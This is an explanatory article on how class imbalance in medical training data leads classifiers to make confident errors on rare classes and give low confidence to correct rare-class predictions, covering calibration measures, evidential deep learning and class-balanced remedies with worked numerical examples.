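# How class imbalance distorts a classifier's confidence: confident errors on rare classes and low confidence in correct rare-class predictions

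## What a confidence score means when some classes are rare

A classifier assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. It might assign a skin lesion to a type of lesion, a tumour to a subtype, or a list of symptoms to a disease. Most classifiers also give a confidence score, which is the probability they assign to the predicted class. Class imbalance, a large difference between classes in the number of training examples, is normal in medical data because most diseases are uncommon and some are very uncommon. Classifiers trained on such data tend to assign many cases from rare classes, those with few examples, to some other class with high confidence. They also tend to give low confidence to many of the rare cases they classify correctly. Researchers disagree about the cause, and about whether either pattern is a fault.

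The meaning of a confidence score matters in practice because hospitals could use the score to divide work between machine and clinician. Xia, Dang and colleagues describe one such arrangement in *Uncertainty-aware Health Diagnostics via Class-balanced Evidential Deep Learning*. The system's diagnosis stands when uncertainty is low, and a doctor takes over when it is fairly high. When uncertainty is extreme, the system ignores the input or prompts for new data. This approach, called selective prediction, protects patients only if the errors fall among the uncertain cases, because no clinician reviews a wrong diagnosis made with high confidence.

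Referring uncertain cases can even worsen a model's performance on the cases that remain. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, trained models to detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. One model, MedFuse, had an AUC of 0.739 on all cases but an average of 0.705 over a range of referral thresholds, even though setting aside uncertain cases should have raised it. Results varied widely between conditions. They attribute the drop to the models assigning high uncertainty to correct predictions and low uncertainty to wrong ones, especially for underrepresented conditions. Rarity alone may explain part of this. When a condition is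 rare, nearly all predicted probabilities are close to zero, so the ones nearest 50%, which a referral rule removes first, belong to the patients most likely to have it.

Clinicians do not reliably catch a model's errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians working alone were right 63% of the time on cases where the AI's predictions were inaccurate, but 53% of the time when they saw those predictions. Withholding the uncertain predictions brought their accuracy back up to 62%, but they then missed 46% of the true conditions, compared with 39% when they worked alone.

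HAM10000, a much-used collection of skin images, shows how large the imbalance can be. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) released it for training diagnostic networks in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*. It holds 10,015 images in seven classes. The largest class, ordinary moles (melanocytic nevi), has 6,705 images (66.9%), and the smallest, dermatofibroma, has 115 (1.1%). Xia and colleagues give the largest class's share as 67.1%. The rarest class in the data is not the most dangerous. Dermatofibroma is benign, as Tschandl and colleagues explain, while melanoma, which is deadly, has 1,113 images.

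These shares depend on where the images were collected. Nevi make up 94% of the images from one Viennese monitoring system and about 36% of those from a skin cancer practice in Queensland. Melanoma makes up 0.6% of the images from the first source and 15% from the second. A classifier trained on the pooled images learns from class frequencies that match neither source, which matters when deciding what a correct probability would be.

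### From raw scores to probabilities

A neural network for classification ends in one raw score per class, zₖ for class k. The usual way of turning these scores into probabilities is the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier gives an image scores of 4 for nevus, 2 for melanoma and 1 for dermatofibroma. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, so the classifier predicts nevus with a confidence of 84%.

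Softmax keeps only the differences between the scores. The scores −6, −8 and −9 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, so if low scores for every class indicated that an image resembles nothing in the training data, softmax would discard that information. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warn against reading softmax output as the model's confidence for a related reason. The network extrapolates, and can assign a probability near 1 to a case far from all training data. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, rotated an image of a handwritten 1 in steps, and a standard network classified it with high probability as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees.

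Training gives some reason to read softmax scores as probabilities. Developers usually train these networks to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the expected loss is lowest only when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Training therefore pushes each class's score towards that class's share of similar-looking cases in the population that supplied the training data, which depends partly on how common the class is. In practice, large networks become overconfident, because once they classify nearly every training example correctly, they can lower the loss further just by raising their confidence.

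### Calibration and what an average conceals

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If a classifier gives 100 predictions a confidence of 80% each, 80 of them should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n predictions into bins of similar confidence, B₁, B₂ and so on, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

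ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

For example, suppose 100 predictions are split into two bins by confidence. The upper bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 90%, and 51 of them are right, so the accuracy is 85% and the gap is 5 points. The lower bin has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 60%, and 20 of them are right, so the accuracy is 50% and the gap is 10 points. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

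Because ECE gives every case equal weight, it can hide poor calibration on rare classes. For example, a classifier might assign 95% confidence to every prediction on 10,000 cases, 100 of which belong to a rare class. If it gets 9,405 of the 9,900 common cases right (95%) but only 15 of the 100 rare cases, its overall accuracy is 94.2%. The ECE is then 0.008, which most readers would consider excellent, even though confidence exceeds accuracy by 80 percentage points on the rare class.

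The ECE can even be zero while the rare class is as poorly calibrated as before. This happens if the classifier gets 9,485 of the common cases right, slightly more than its confidence implies, which brings total accuracy to exactly 95%. Even when rare cases have their own bin, a class that makes up 1% of cases can add at most 0.01 to the ECE. Lechuga López and colleagues found this problem in their intensive-care data, where MedFuse had an overall ECE of about two percentage points but was severely miscalibrated on individual conditions.

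Other overall scores have the same weakness. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026), in *MIRROR*, trained a small prototype to find 14 conditions in chest X-rays and measured its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the condition is present, 0 if not). It scored 0.045, where lower is better. A predictor that ignores the image and always returns each condition's frequency would score 0.047. At the default threshold of 50%, the prototype never reported 11 of the 14 conditions in any of the 12,000 test images. Yet it had learned something about all of them. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), present in 2.7% of images, its AUC was 0.830. The training was very light (four passes over 7,200 low-resolution images), so the result is little evidence about good X-ray classifiers. But it shows that a network can rank cases sensibly while giving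 nearly all of them a probability too low to act on.

A predictor can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which patient to examine. The predictor that ignores the image gives every patient a 2.7% probability of cardiomegaly, and 2.7% of them have it.

An obvious fix is to compute the ECE separately for each class, but grouping cases by predicted class and by true class can give opposite results. Suppose 100 lesions look exactly alike, and 95 are nevi and 5 are dermatofibromas. The classifier should label each one a nevus with 95% confidence. If we group the cases by predicted class, calibration is perfect, because 95 of the 100 lesions labelled nevus are nevi. If we group them by true class, the five dermatofibromas have a confidence of 95% and an accuracy of zero. Lechuga López and colleagues define their class-specific error by predicted class but estimate it over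 the cases whose true label is that class, so their figures measure error by true class, not the quantity they defined. A clinician, who sees the prediction and does not yet know the truth, can only check calibration by predicted class. Grouping by true class is still how to find out which patients bear the errors.

### Uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from ambiguity

A probability of 50% can reflect either chance or a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give 50% in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no amount of study would help them predict a fair toss.

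Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the cases themselves, which *JUCAL* (2026) attributes to overlap between classes and to randomness such as label errors. More training examples of the same kind should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The division between the two depends on which measurements are used, though. Two kinds of lesion that overlap completely in a photograph may be distinguishable under a microscope.

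For a rare class, the next step depends on the source of the uncertainty. If a network assigns low confidence to a dermatofibroma because it was trained on so few, the answer is to collect more of them. If this particular dermatofibroma looks just like a nevus, more photographs won't help and the patient needs another test. A doctor can't tell from a softmax probability of 50% which of the two applies.

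Researchers estimate epistemic uncertainty in several ways. A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution over weights, which the training data narrow. Gal and Ghahramani's Monte Carlo dropout runs one trained network many times on the same case, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed this method as a simpler alternative.

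If all five networks in an ensemble give melanoma 50%, that suggests the case is ambiguous. If they give 90%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 10%, the average is still 50%, but the spread suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify the image. These methods all require extra computation because they process each case several times.

### Evidence and the Dirichlet distribution

In evidential deep learning (EDL), the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of probabilities, and a short calculation turns the evidence into both probabilities and an uncertainty score. This needs only one pass through the network, which Yoon and Kim (2025) consider EDL's main attraction in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*. Most later work on rare classes builds on the form of EDL that Sensoy and colleagues introduced.

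The calculation for K classes runs as follows.

1. The network outputs evidence eₖ for each class k. Evidence is zero or positive, never negative.
2. Each class gets a starting amount of 1, the Dirichlet prior, so its Dirichlet parameter is eₖ + 1.
3. The total is S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1), which equals all the evidence plus K.
4. The probability of class k is (eₖ + 1) / S.
5. The uncertainty mass is K / S. It equals 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates.

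The name comes from the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. When all its parameters are 1, every set of probabilities is equally likely. As the parameters grow, the distribution tightens around its average, which is the probability in step 4. Evidence works like a count of observations, added to one imaginary observation per class. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the rest give S = 50, a probability of 41/50 (82%) for that class, and an uncertainty mass of 0.2.

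An example with three classes shows how probability and uncertainty mass can differ. The evidence values are listed in the order nevus, melanoma, dermatofibroma.

| Case | Evidence | S | Probabilities | Uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 27, 0, 0 | 30 | 93%, 3%, 3% | 0.10 |
| Weak evidence | 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.75 |
| Conflicting evidence | 13, 13, 1 | 30 | 47%, 47%, 7% | 0.10 |

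Weak and conflicting evidence lead to almost the same confidence, 50% and 47%, but the uncertainty mass is high when evidence is weak and low when it conflicts. In the conflicting case, the network finds a lot of evidence, but it supports different classes. A hospital that refers cases to a doctor when confidence is below 80% will therefore refer the conflicting case, while one that refers cases when the uncertainty mass is above 0.5 will not. Papers also compute other scores from the same Dirichlet distribution. Xia and colleagues use an entropy, for example, so "uncertainty" may mean different quantities in different papers. Sensoy and colleagues interpret the uncertainty mass as epistemic uncertainty, but later critics dispute this.

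The Dirichlet prior is easy to confuse with class frequencies, which are also called priors. The probability in step 4 can be rewritten as eₖ/S plus an equal share of the uncertainty mass. With no evidence, each of the three classes therefore gets a probability of one third, even though HAM10000 contains 58 nevi for every dermatofibroma. Standard EDL starts every case with equal class probabilities, so any preference for the common classes must come from the evidence.

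During training, the loss function favours evidence for the true class, and a penalty term pushes evidence for the other classes towards zero. Sensoy and colleagues noticed that a network may still learn to treat a visual pattern as evidence for one class when some training examples with that pattern belong to other classes. If these counter-examples are few, reducing the evidence can raise the loss on the many examples that fit the pattern by more than it lowers the loss on the counter-examples, so the misleading evidence stays. A rare class that resembles a common one is a small group of counter-examples of this kind, although Sensoy and colleagues were not writing about class imbalance.

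### Two errors, and four accounts of them

Suppose a hospital acts on every prediction with a confidence of at least t and refers the rest. A confident error on a rare class occurs when the classifier assigns a rare-class case to another class with a confidence of at least t. A correct rare-class prediction counts as low-confidence when its confidence is below t. In the table, a dermatofibroma with the strong evidence for nevus would produce a confident error at any threshold up to 93%, and one with the weak evidence would produce a correct but low-confidence prediction at any threshold above 50%.

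Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-view Evidential Learning with Adaptive Prior*, report both confident errors and low confidence in correct predictions for Her2 breast tumours, a class with few examples in their data. Together, these problems can send the wrong cases to doctors for review. Suppose a classifier is given 100 rare cases. It recognises 40 with 55% confidence and assigns the other 60 to a common class with 93% confidence. With t at 80%, doctors re-examine the 40 patients who were diagnosed correctly, while the 60 who were misdiagnosed go home with the wrong diagnosis. Low confidence in correct predictions mostly wastes clinical time, but confident errors lead to missed disease.

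A better confidence score changes how a classifier's answers are ranked but not the answers themselves, so its benefit is limited by how many of them are right. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) show in *One Score, Two Decisions* that if a fraction p of all predictions is right and the system answers a fraction c of the cases, its accuracy on the answered cases cannot exceed p/c. They tested eight small language models on real patients with ultra-rare diseases, where "rare" refers to the population and not to the training text. The best model put the correct disease first in 4.6% of cases. If it answered only a tenth of the cases, even a perfect confidence score could not raise its accuracy on them above 46%. Larger models put the correct disease first in 16% to 22% of cases, so at the same coverage the formula no longer limits their accuracy. If a classifier hardly ever recognises a rare class,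 improving its predictions should come before improving its confidence scores.

Neither error proves that a network has learned badly. The five dermatofibromas looked identical to the 95 nevi, so the classifier was as good as the photographs allowed, even though it got all five wrong with confidence at any threshold up to 95%. The accounts disagree on this point.

Chen and colleagues, like Xia and colleagues, think training gives rare classes too little evidence, and they would even out the evidence across classes. Others regard confidence that follows class frequencies as correct for the population the training data came from, and would recalculate it when the classifier is used in a population with different frequencies. Some go further and object to rebalancing, which makes classes count equally in training by resampling the data or weighting the loss. They argue that rebalancing distorts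 the probabilities, and that lowering the threshold for acting on a rare disease serves the same purpose without distorting them. Still others argue that a classifier should return a set of candidate labels instead of a single probability, with a guarantee for each class of how often the set contains the true label. A guarantee for all cases together is not enough. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports that sets designed to contain the true label 90% of the time fell 51 percentage points short of that target on the rarer class of Tox21, a collection of chemicals tested for toxicity.

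## The argument that training gives rare classes too little evidence

One group of researchers uses evidential deep learning (EDL) to argue that both problems, confident errors on rare classes and low confidence in correct rare-class predictions, come from a fault in what the network learns. In *Hybrid-EDL*, Xia, Han and colleagues at Cambridge (2022) noted that EDL had worked well on well-curated data, but that the effect of class imbalance on it was poorly understood. They studied EDL on synthetic and real health data with imbalanced classes, and proposed oversampling the rare classes and then recalibrating the network.

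In 2024, Xia and colleagues argued that training gives rare classes too little evidence because the loss weights each class by its share of the data, and the Dirichlet prior gives every class the same starting point, however hard it is to learn. Chen and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to data with several views. They took their class weighting from the Hybrid-EDL work, so they did not arrive at the idea independently.

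### Common classes dominate the training loss

Training minimises the average loss over all N examples. If class c has N_c examples, and L_c is the average loss on those examples, we can group the terms by class:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Lᵢ = Σ_c (N_c / N) × L_c

Each class therefore counts in proportion to its size. In the skin image collection HAM10000, nevi have about 58 times the weight of dermatofibromas by exact image count, or 61 times by Xia and colleagues' rounded shares of 67.1% and 1.1%. With the exact counts and an ordinary cross-entropy loss, raising the probability of the true class from 90% to 91% on every nevus lowers the total loss about as much as raising it from 10% to 19% on every dermatofibroma. Xia and colleagues conclude that training could leave errors and overconfidence on rare classes uncorrected.

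Training with the loss that both groups use can make an error more confident. This loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. When the amounts of evidence are whole numbers, it equals 1/α + 1/(α+1) + … + 1/(S−1), where α is the true class's evidence plus 1, and S is the total of evidence and prior. A network with three classes might find a pattern shared by nevi and dermatofibromas, but nothing that distinguishes them. Suppose it gives every such lesion 27 units of evidence for nevus and none for the other classes, so its confidence is 93%. The loss is then 0.07 on a nevus and 3.96 on a dermatofibroma. Doubling the evidence raises confidence to 96%, lowers the loss on a nevus to 0.04 and raises the loss on a dermatofibroma to 4.61. This reduces the average loss only if nevi outnumber dermatofibromas by enough.

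| Nevi per dermatofibroma | Total loss with 27 units | Total loss with 54 units |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 8.03 | 6.70 |
| 1 | 4.03 | 4.65 |

With HAM10000's class proportions, the network lowers its loss by becoming more certain, even about the dermatofibroma it gets wrong, but the same change raises the loss when the classes are equal in size. The calculation leaves out the penalty term, which limits how far evidence can grow.

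*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that small networks trained on 30 imbalanced two-class datasets learned the common class first. Accuracy on the common class reached at least 99% within three passes over the training data. Accuracy on the rare class usually fell to zero at first, because the networks assigned almost everything to the common class, and rose only later. On three balanced datasets, the networks learned both classes at about the same pace.

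The networks eventually fit the rare training examples almost perfectly, but they recognised new rare cases much less often than new common ones. Mustapha and colleagues infer that the networks had overfitted the rare examples to keep the loss low. The rare classes' small weight in the loss therefore only delayed learning of the training examples, and the lasting errors were on new cases.

EDL may face a further obstacle specific to it. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) gives a theorem that if the network outputs no evidence for any class, a training case produces no gradient, so the network learns nothing from it. A similar problem can affect a single class. Chen and colleagues' networks end in a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero. If a rare case has a negative score for its true class, its gradient can reduce the evidence for the wrong class but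 cannot directly raise the evidence for the right one. The theorem applies to all classes, but a class with few examples has fewer chances to leave the zero-evidence state.

### The same starting amount for every class

The second proposed cause is the Dirichlet prior, the starting amount of 1 that standard EDL gives each class. Xia and colleagues object that it doesn't account for differences in how hard the classes are to learn. Their version of the loss also penalises every case for moving away from this prior, with the same strength for all classes. They suggest that a better prior could do a similar job to lowering an ordinary classifier's threshold for predicting a rare class.

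Chen and colleagues note that a uniform prior matters most when there is little evidence. If a seven-class network, such as one trained on HAM10000, outputs 60 units of evidence for nevus and none for any other class, its confidence is 61/67, or 91%. If it outputs only 3 units for dermatofibroma, its confidence is 4/10, or 40%, even though it again outputs none for any other class. The prior makes up about a tenth of the total in the first case and seven tenths in the second.

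This helps explain low confidence in correct rare-class predictions, but it explains confident errors less well. If we raise dermatofibroma's starting amount from 1 to 5 and leave the evidence unchanged, confidence in the correct dermatofibroma prediction rises from 40% to 57%. But if the image with 60 units of evidence for nevus is really a dermatofibroma, confidence in the wrong answer falls only from 91% to 86%. Changing the starting amount during training could also change the evidence the network learns to output, so the full effect may be larger.

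Xia and colleagues also object that the uniform prior does not match the real distribution of classes. This is confusing, because a prior that matched it would give nevi a much larger starting amount than dermatofibromas. Xia and colleagues want rare classes to start with more, to compensate for being harder to learn. Their case therefore depends on rare classes being harder to learn, which they can't establish by pointing out that the prior is uniform.

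### Imbalance in CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten equally large classes, so researchers can create imbalance by discarding images. Xia and colleagues took VGG16, an image network already trained on a large photo collection, and gave it a final layer that outputs Dirichlet parameters. They trained it with the EDL loss on balanced data, and again after removing images from some classes so that the class sizes formed steps. Xia's doctoral thesis, *Reliable and decentralised deep learning for physiological data* (2024), describes the experiment more fully and reports that the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest.

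For each training set, they plotted the number of images per class and the uncertainty of correct and wrong predictions within each class, and marked the uncertainty threshold that best identified the errors. With balanced training data, wrong predictions had higher uncertainty than correct ones in all ten classes. With imbalanced data, wrong predictions on the rarest classes had very low uncertainty, so a hospital that referred only uncertain cases would have missed these errors.

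The meaning of "low uncertainty" here depends on the score. Xia and colleagues call it differential entropy, which measures how widely the Dirichlet distribution spreads over possible sets of probabilities. However, the formula they print gives the average entropy of the class probabilities, which can never be negative. The thesis later sets a threshold of −60 on the score, so the plots presumably show true differential entropy, which falls as evidence accumulates. On this reading, when the network misclassified rare images with low uncertainty, it had plenty of evidence for the wrong class.

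The thesis also reports plain EDL's results at several levels of imbalance. In the table, average accuracy gives each class equal weight. The last column is the AUC for misclassification detection, which is the chance that a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Largest class / smallest class | Average accuracy across classes | ECE | Misclassification AUC |
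|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (balanced) | 87.1% | 0.100 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 83.0% | 0.134 | 0.723 |
| 50 | 76.4% | 0.166 | 0.688 |
| 100 | 70.0% | 0.213 | 0.643 |

All three measures worsen steadily. The last AUC varied widely between training runs (its standard deviation was 0.075), so the difference between ratios of 50 and 100 means little, but the fall from 0.815 is too large to dismiss. Some of the decline may come simply from having fewer images, because discarding images made the training set smaller as well as less balanced. Xia reports no comparison with an equally small balanced set.

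Xia and colleagues found a similar decline with heartbeat recordings. They kept only normal beats and one abnormal type, then discarded more and more of the abnormal beats. As the abnormal class shrank from 35.3% to 17.7% of the original dataset's size, plain EDL's misclassification AUC fell from 0.878 to 0.679. They report 0.587 at 8.8%, but that figure and the two next to it match those they give for an ordinary softmax network on lung sounds to three decimal places. This may be a copying error, so the results at 35.3% and 17.7% are better evidence than the one at 8.8%.

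### Her2 tumours and the combination of data views

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with BRCA, a breast cancer dataset with more than one data view of each tumour. They trained an evidential network on each view and plotted the evidence it assigned to training examples from three classes, Her2, Normal and Basal. For Her2 tumours, the network assigned much of the evidence to Normal in the first view and to Basal in the second. It typically assigned little evidence to the Her2 tumours it classified correctly, so its confidence in those predictions was low.

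Chen and colleagues describe this as evidence drifting towards classes with more data. Class size cannot be the whole explanation, because the evidence went to a different class in each view while the class sizes stayed the same. Which class Her2 resembles in each kind of measurement must matter too. They also give no class sizes for BRCA. The example shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is, because they do not report how often the errors occurred, and BRCA is not among the five datasets on which they measured performance.

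Chen and colleagues argue that combining views can spread an error instead of correcting it, because a wrong view with high confidence outweighs a correct view with low confidence. This can happen with their own method, which averages the evidence from the views, weighting each by 1 minus its uncertainty mass. The table applies this rule to two invented Her2 tumours, listing the evidence in the order Her2, Normal, Basal.

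| First view | Second view | Combined evidence | Highest probability | Uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 27, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 1.1, 17.4, 0 | Normal, 86% | 0.14 |
| 0, 27, 0 | 0, 0, 27 | 0, 13.5, 13.5 | Normal and Basal, 48% each | 0.10 |

For the first tumour, the second view alone would have given the right answer with 67% confidence. The first view is wrong, but its uncertainty mass is only 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the second, so it gets almost twice the weight and the combined answer is wrong with 86% confidence. A plain average would also have been wrong, but with 81% confidence. Weighting views by their certainty increases confidence in the wrong answer when the wrong view is the more certain one.

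The second tumour is closer to the BRCA example, in which the two views err in different directions. The evidence conflicts, and both confidence and uncertainty mass are low, so only a referral rule based on confidence would send this case to a doctor.

Chen and colleagues also measured evidence and uncertainty for each class in Trusted Multi-view Classification (TMC), an earlier method that combines evidence from several views. On images of handwritten digits, TMC assigned much more evidence to classes with many training examples. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, its uncertainty was low for common classes and much higher for rare ones. This fits the complaint about low confidence on rare classes better than the complaint about confident errors. Some of the extra uncertainty was justified, since TMC correctly classified 90% of the animals from the most common third of classes but only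 43% of those from the rarest third.

### Whether a small share of the loss makes confidence wrong

The first of the two arguments that Xia and colleagues call lemmas proves that common classes dominate the loss, but it does not follow that the resulting confidence is wrong. Of the 100 identical lesions described earlier, 95 are nevi and 5 are dermatofibromas. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives nevus a probability of 95%, because nevi carry 95% of the weight. If both classes had equal weight, the loss would be lowest at 50%, which would misstate the chance that such a lesion is a nevus. As those who think confidence should follow class frequencies point out, the common class's dominance makes the probability correct in this example.

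If the two kinds of lesion look nothing alike, the weights have little effect on the final result. The network can lower its loss on one class without raising it on the other, so a small weight only slows learning. Mustapha and colleagues found an example in a dataset of network attacks with 110 common cases for every rare one. The classes were well separated, and their model learned both at the same rate and recognised both in new data.

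The argument is strongest between these extremes, when the images contain a distinguishing sign but the network fails to learn it from a handful of examples. The number of rare examples then matters as well as their share. Mustapha and colleagues compared two datasets with similar overlap between classes and about 40 common cases for each rare one. The network ignored the rare class early in training on the dataset with only 7 rare examples, but not on the other, a mammography dataset. They attribute the difference to the tiny number of rare examples, since the classes' weights in the loss were almost the same in both datasets. They also found that random oversampling, which evens out the weights by repeating rare examples, improved recognition of rare cases, mostly by sacrificing recognition of common ones. It still left a large gap on the most imbalanced datasets, so the weights are at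 most part of the cause.

A network can fail to learn a distinction and still give calibrated probabilities. If the 100 lesions did differ in some detail that the network had not learned to use, it would still give each of them a 95% probability of being a nevus, and 95% of them would be nevi. Its probabilities would therefore be calibrated, even though a better network would recognise the dermatofibromas.

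Chen and colleagues' own figures often show better calibration on rare classes than on common ones. The team tested six existing evidential methods on five datasets and reported the ECE separately for the most common, middle and rarest thirds of the classes. In 21 of the 30 comparisons, the error was smaller on the rarest third than on the most common third. On the animal photographs, TMC's error was 37 percentage points for the common classes and 20 for the rare ones. TMC was right about 90% of the time on the common classes, so overconfidence can account for at most about 10 of the 37 points. Most of the error came from too little confidence in common-class predictions.

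The same figures indicate that some of TMC's predictions on the middle or rare classes were probably overconfident. Its error over all the animal classes together was 17 points, lower than in any of the three groups, which can happen only if errors in opposite directions cancel out. But Chen and colleagues grouped the cases by true class and used a balanced test set. Under those conditions, even a network whose probabilities were correct for its training population could look underconfident on common classes and overconfident on rare ones.

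The clinical data are also inconclusive. On the full heartbeat dataset, with five classes, plain EDL averaged only 39% accuracy across classes, yet its misclassification AUC was 0.843, so its errors were fairly easy to detect despite severe imbalance. But that AUC pools all the classes, and Xia acknowledges that the clinical test sets had too few cases per class to measure calibration for each one. The heartbeat test set had 500 recordings, and the rarest class makes up 0.5% of the data, which amounts to two or three recordings.

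## Remedies that even out evidence across classes

Rare classes may get too little evidence because they count for little in the loss and start from the same prior as every other class. One remedy is to give them more weight in the loss and a larger prior. Class-balanced EDL (Xia et al., 2024) does both. Fairness-Aware Multi-view Evidential Learning (FAML; Chen et al., 2025) also penalises uneven evidence and tries to align the data views. Both methods recognise many more rare cases than earlier evidential methods. There is much less evidence that they fix confidence on rare classes, partly because neither group counted confident errors and low-confidence correct predictions separately.

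### Class-balanced EDL

Xia and colleagues first average the loss within each class, then average the results across the C classes:

L′ = (1/C) Σ_c (1/N_c) Σ_{i in c} Lᵢ

Every class now has a weight of 1/C, whatever its size. By Xia and colleagues' rounded class shares, one dermatofibroma in HAM10000 therefore counts as much as 61 nevi. This removes a reason for overconfidence, because the network can no longer lower its loss by adding evidence for nevus when it sees a pattern that both classes share. But the weights add no information about dermatofibromas, which the network still has to learn from the same 60 or so training images.

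They also replace the uniform Dirichlet prior with one that is trained along with the network and gives each class c its own starting amount, β_c. An extra term in the loss pulls these amounts towards N/N_c, the inverse of the class's share of the data, which is about 1.5 for nevi and 91 for dermatofibromas. Xia and colleagues leave the amounts trainable because classes also differ in how hard they are to learn.

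The extra term fixes the ratio of prior evidence between classes more firmly than the amounts. Xia and colleagues describe the term as a divergence between two categorical distributions, which would depend only on proportions. But the formula they print, Σ β_c log(β_c N_c/N), is lowest when each amount is about 37% of its target, or roughly 0.5 for nevi and 33 for dermatofibromas. Under either version, dermatofibroma starts with 61 times as much evidence as nevus. If the prior settled at these proportions, an image with no evidence for any class would be given a 39% probability of being a dermatofibroma and 0.6% of being a nevus. The network can offset this by learning to output more evidence for nevi, so the prior matters most for images that produce little evidence for any class.

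Xia and colleagues tested the method on four classes of lung sounds, the seven classes of HAM10000, and five classes of heartbeats. The largest class makes up 52.8% of the lung sounds and the smallest 7.3%. For the heartbeats, these shares are 58.4% and 0.5%. The figures in the table are averages over five runs, and accuracy gives every class equal weight.

| Data | Method | Average accuracy across classes | ECE | Misclassification AUC |
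|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung sounds | Plain EDL | 26.8% | 0.304 | 0.603 |
| Lung sounds | Class-balanced EDL | 42.2% | 0.163 | 0.640 |
| Skin lesions | Plain EDL | 60.1% | 0.214 | 0.747 |
| Skin lesions | Class-balanced EDL | 76.3% | 0.095 | 0.854 |
| Heartbeats | Plain EDL | 38.8% | 0.175 | 0.843 |
| Heartbeats | Class-balanced EDL | 77.8% | 0.062 | 0.911 |

These gains are large, although plain EDL with simple oversampling of the rare classes already reached 73.5% on skin lesions. The method also improved detection of images that don't belong to the task. In a test by Xia and colleagues, the AUC for telling everyday CIFAR-10 photographs apart from skin images rose from 0.803 to 0.968.

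The lung-sound classifier is still poor. Its Brier score, averaged over classes with equal weight, improved from 0.983 to 0.797, but assigning each of the four classes a probability of 25% for every recording would give a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.75. (This assumes that the squared errors are summed over the classes. The formula that Xia and colleagues print divides by the number of classes, but both reported scores exceed 0.5, the maximum that formula allows for four classes.) The fall in ECE doesn't reveal this because ECE averages over cases, so it mostly describes the common classes.

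The benefit seems to grow with the imbalance. In the two-class heartbeat experiment, class-balanced EDL raised the misclassification AUC from 0.878 to 0.891 when abnormal beats were plentiful, and from 0.679 to 0.756 after Xia and colleagues discarded half of them.

### Which part of class-balanced EDL does the work

Xia and colleagues also ran an ablation, in which they removed parts of the method one at a time, on the five-class heartbeat data.

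| Version | Average accuracy across classes | ECE | Misclassification AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain EDL | 38.8% | 0.175 | 0.843 |
| Trainable prior, ordinary loss | 41.7% | 0.120 | 0.863 |
| Uniform prior, class-averaged loss | 69.4% | 0.079 | 0.876 |
| Prior fixed at N/N_c, class-averaged loss | 75.5% | 0.070 | 0.881 |
| Trainable prior, class-averaged loss | 77.8% | 0.062 | 0.911 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the class-averaged loss, which adds 31 points by itself. The trainable prior adds 3 points by itself and 8 when added to the new loss. The prior is therefore a weak remedy without the new loss, even though the uniform prior is one of the two causes Xia and colleagues identify. The two changes contribute about equally to detecting errors.

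Another result in the ablation suggests that detecting errors well doesn't require balanced evidence. I-EDL, a variant of EDL that weights cases by how informative their evidence is and ignores class size, made far more errors on rare classes than the full class-balanced method and averaged only 45.8% accuracy across classes. But its uncertainty score separated right from wrong predictions almost as well, with a misclassification AUC of 0.902.

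The rarest heartbeat class has only two or three test recordings, so classifying one more of them correctly raises average accuracy by 7 to 10 points. The 2-point difference between the fixed and trainable priors could therefore easily be chance.

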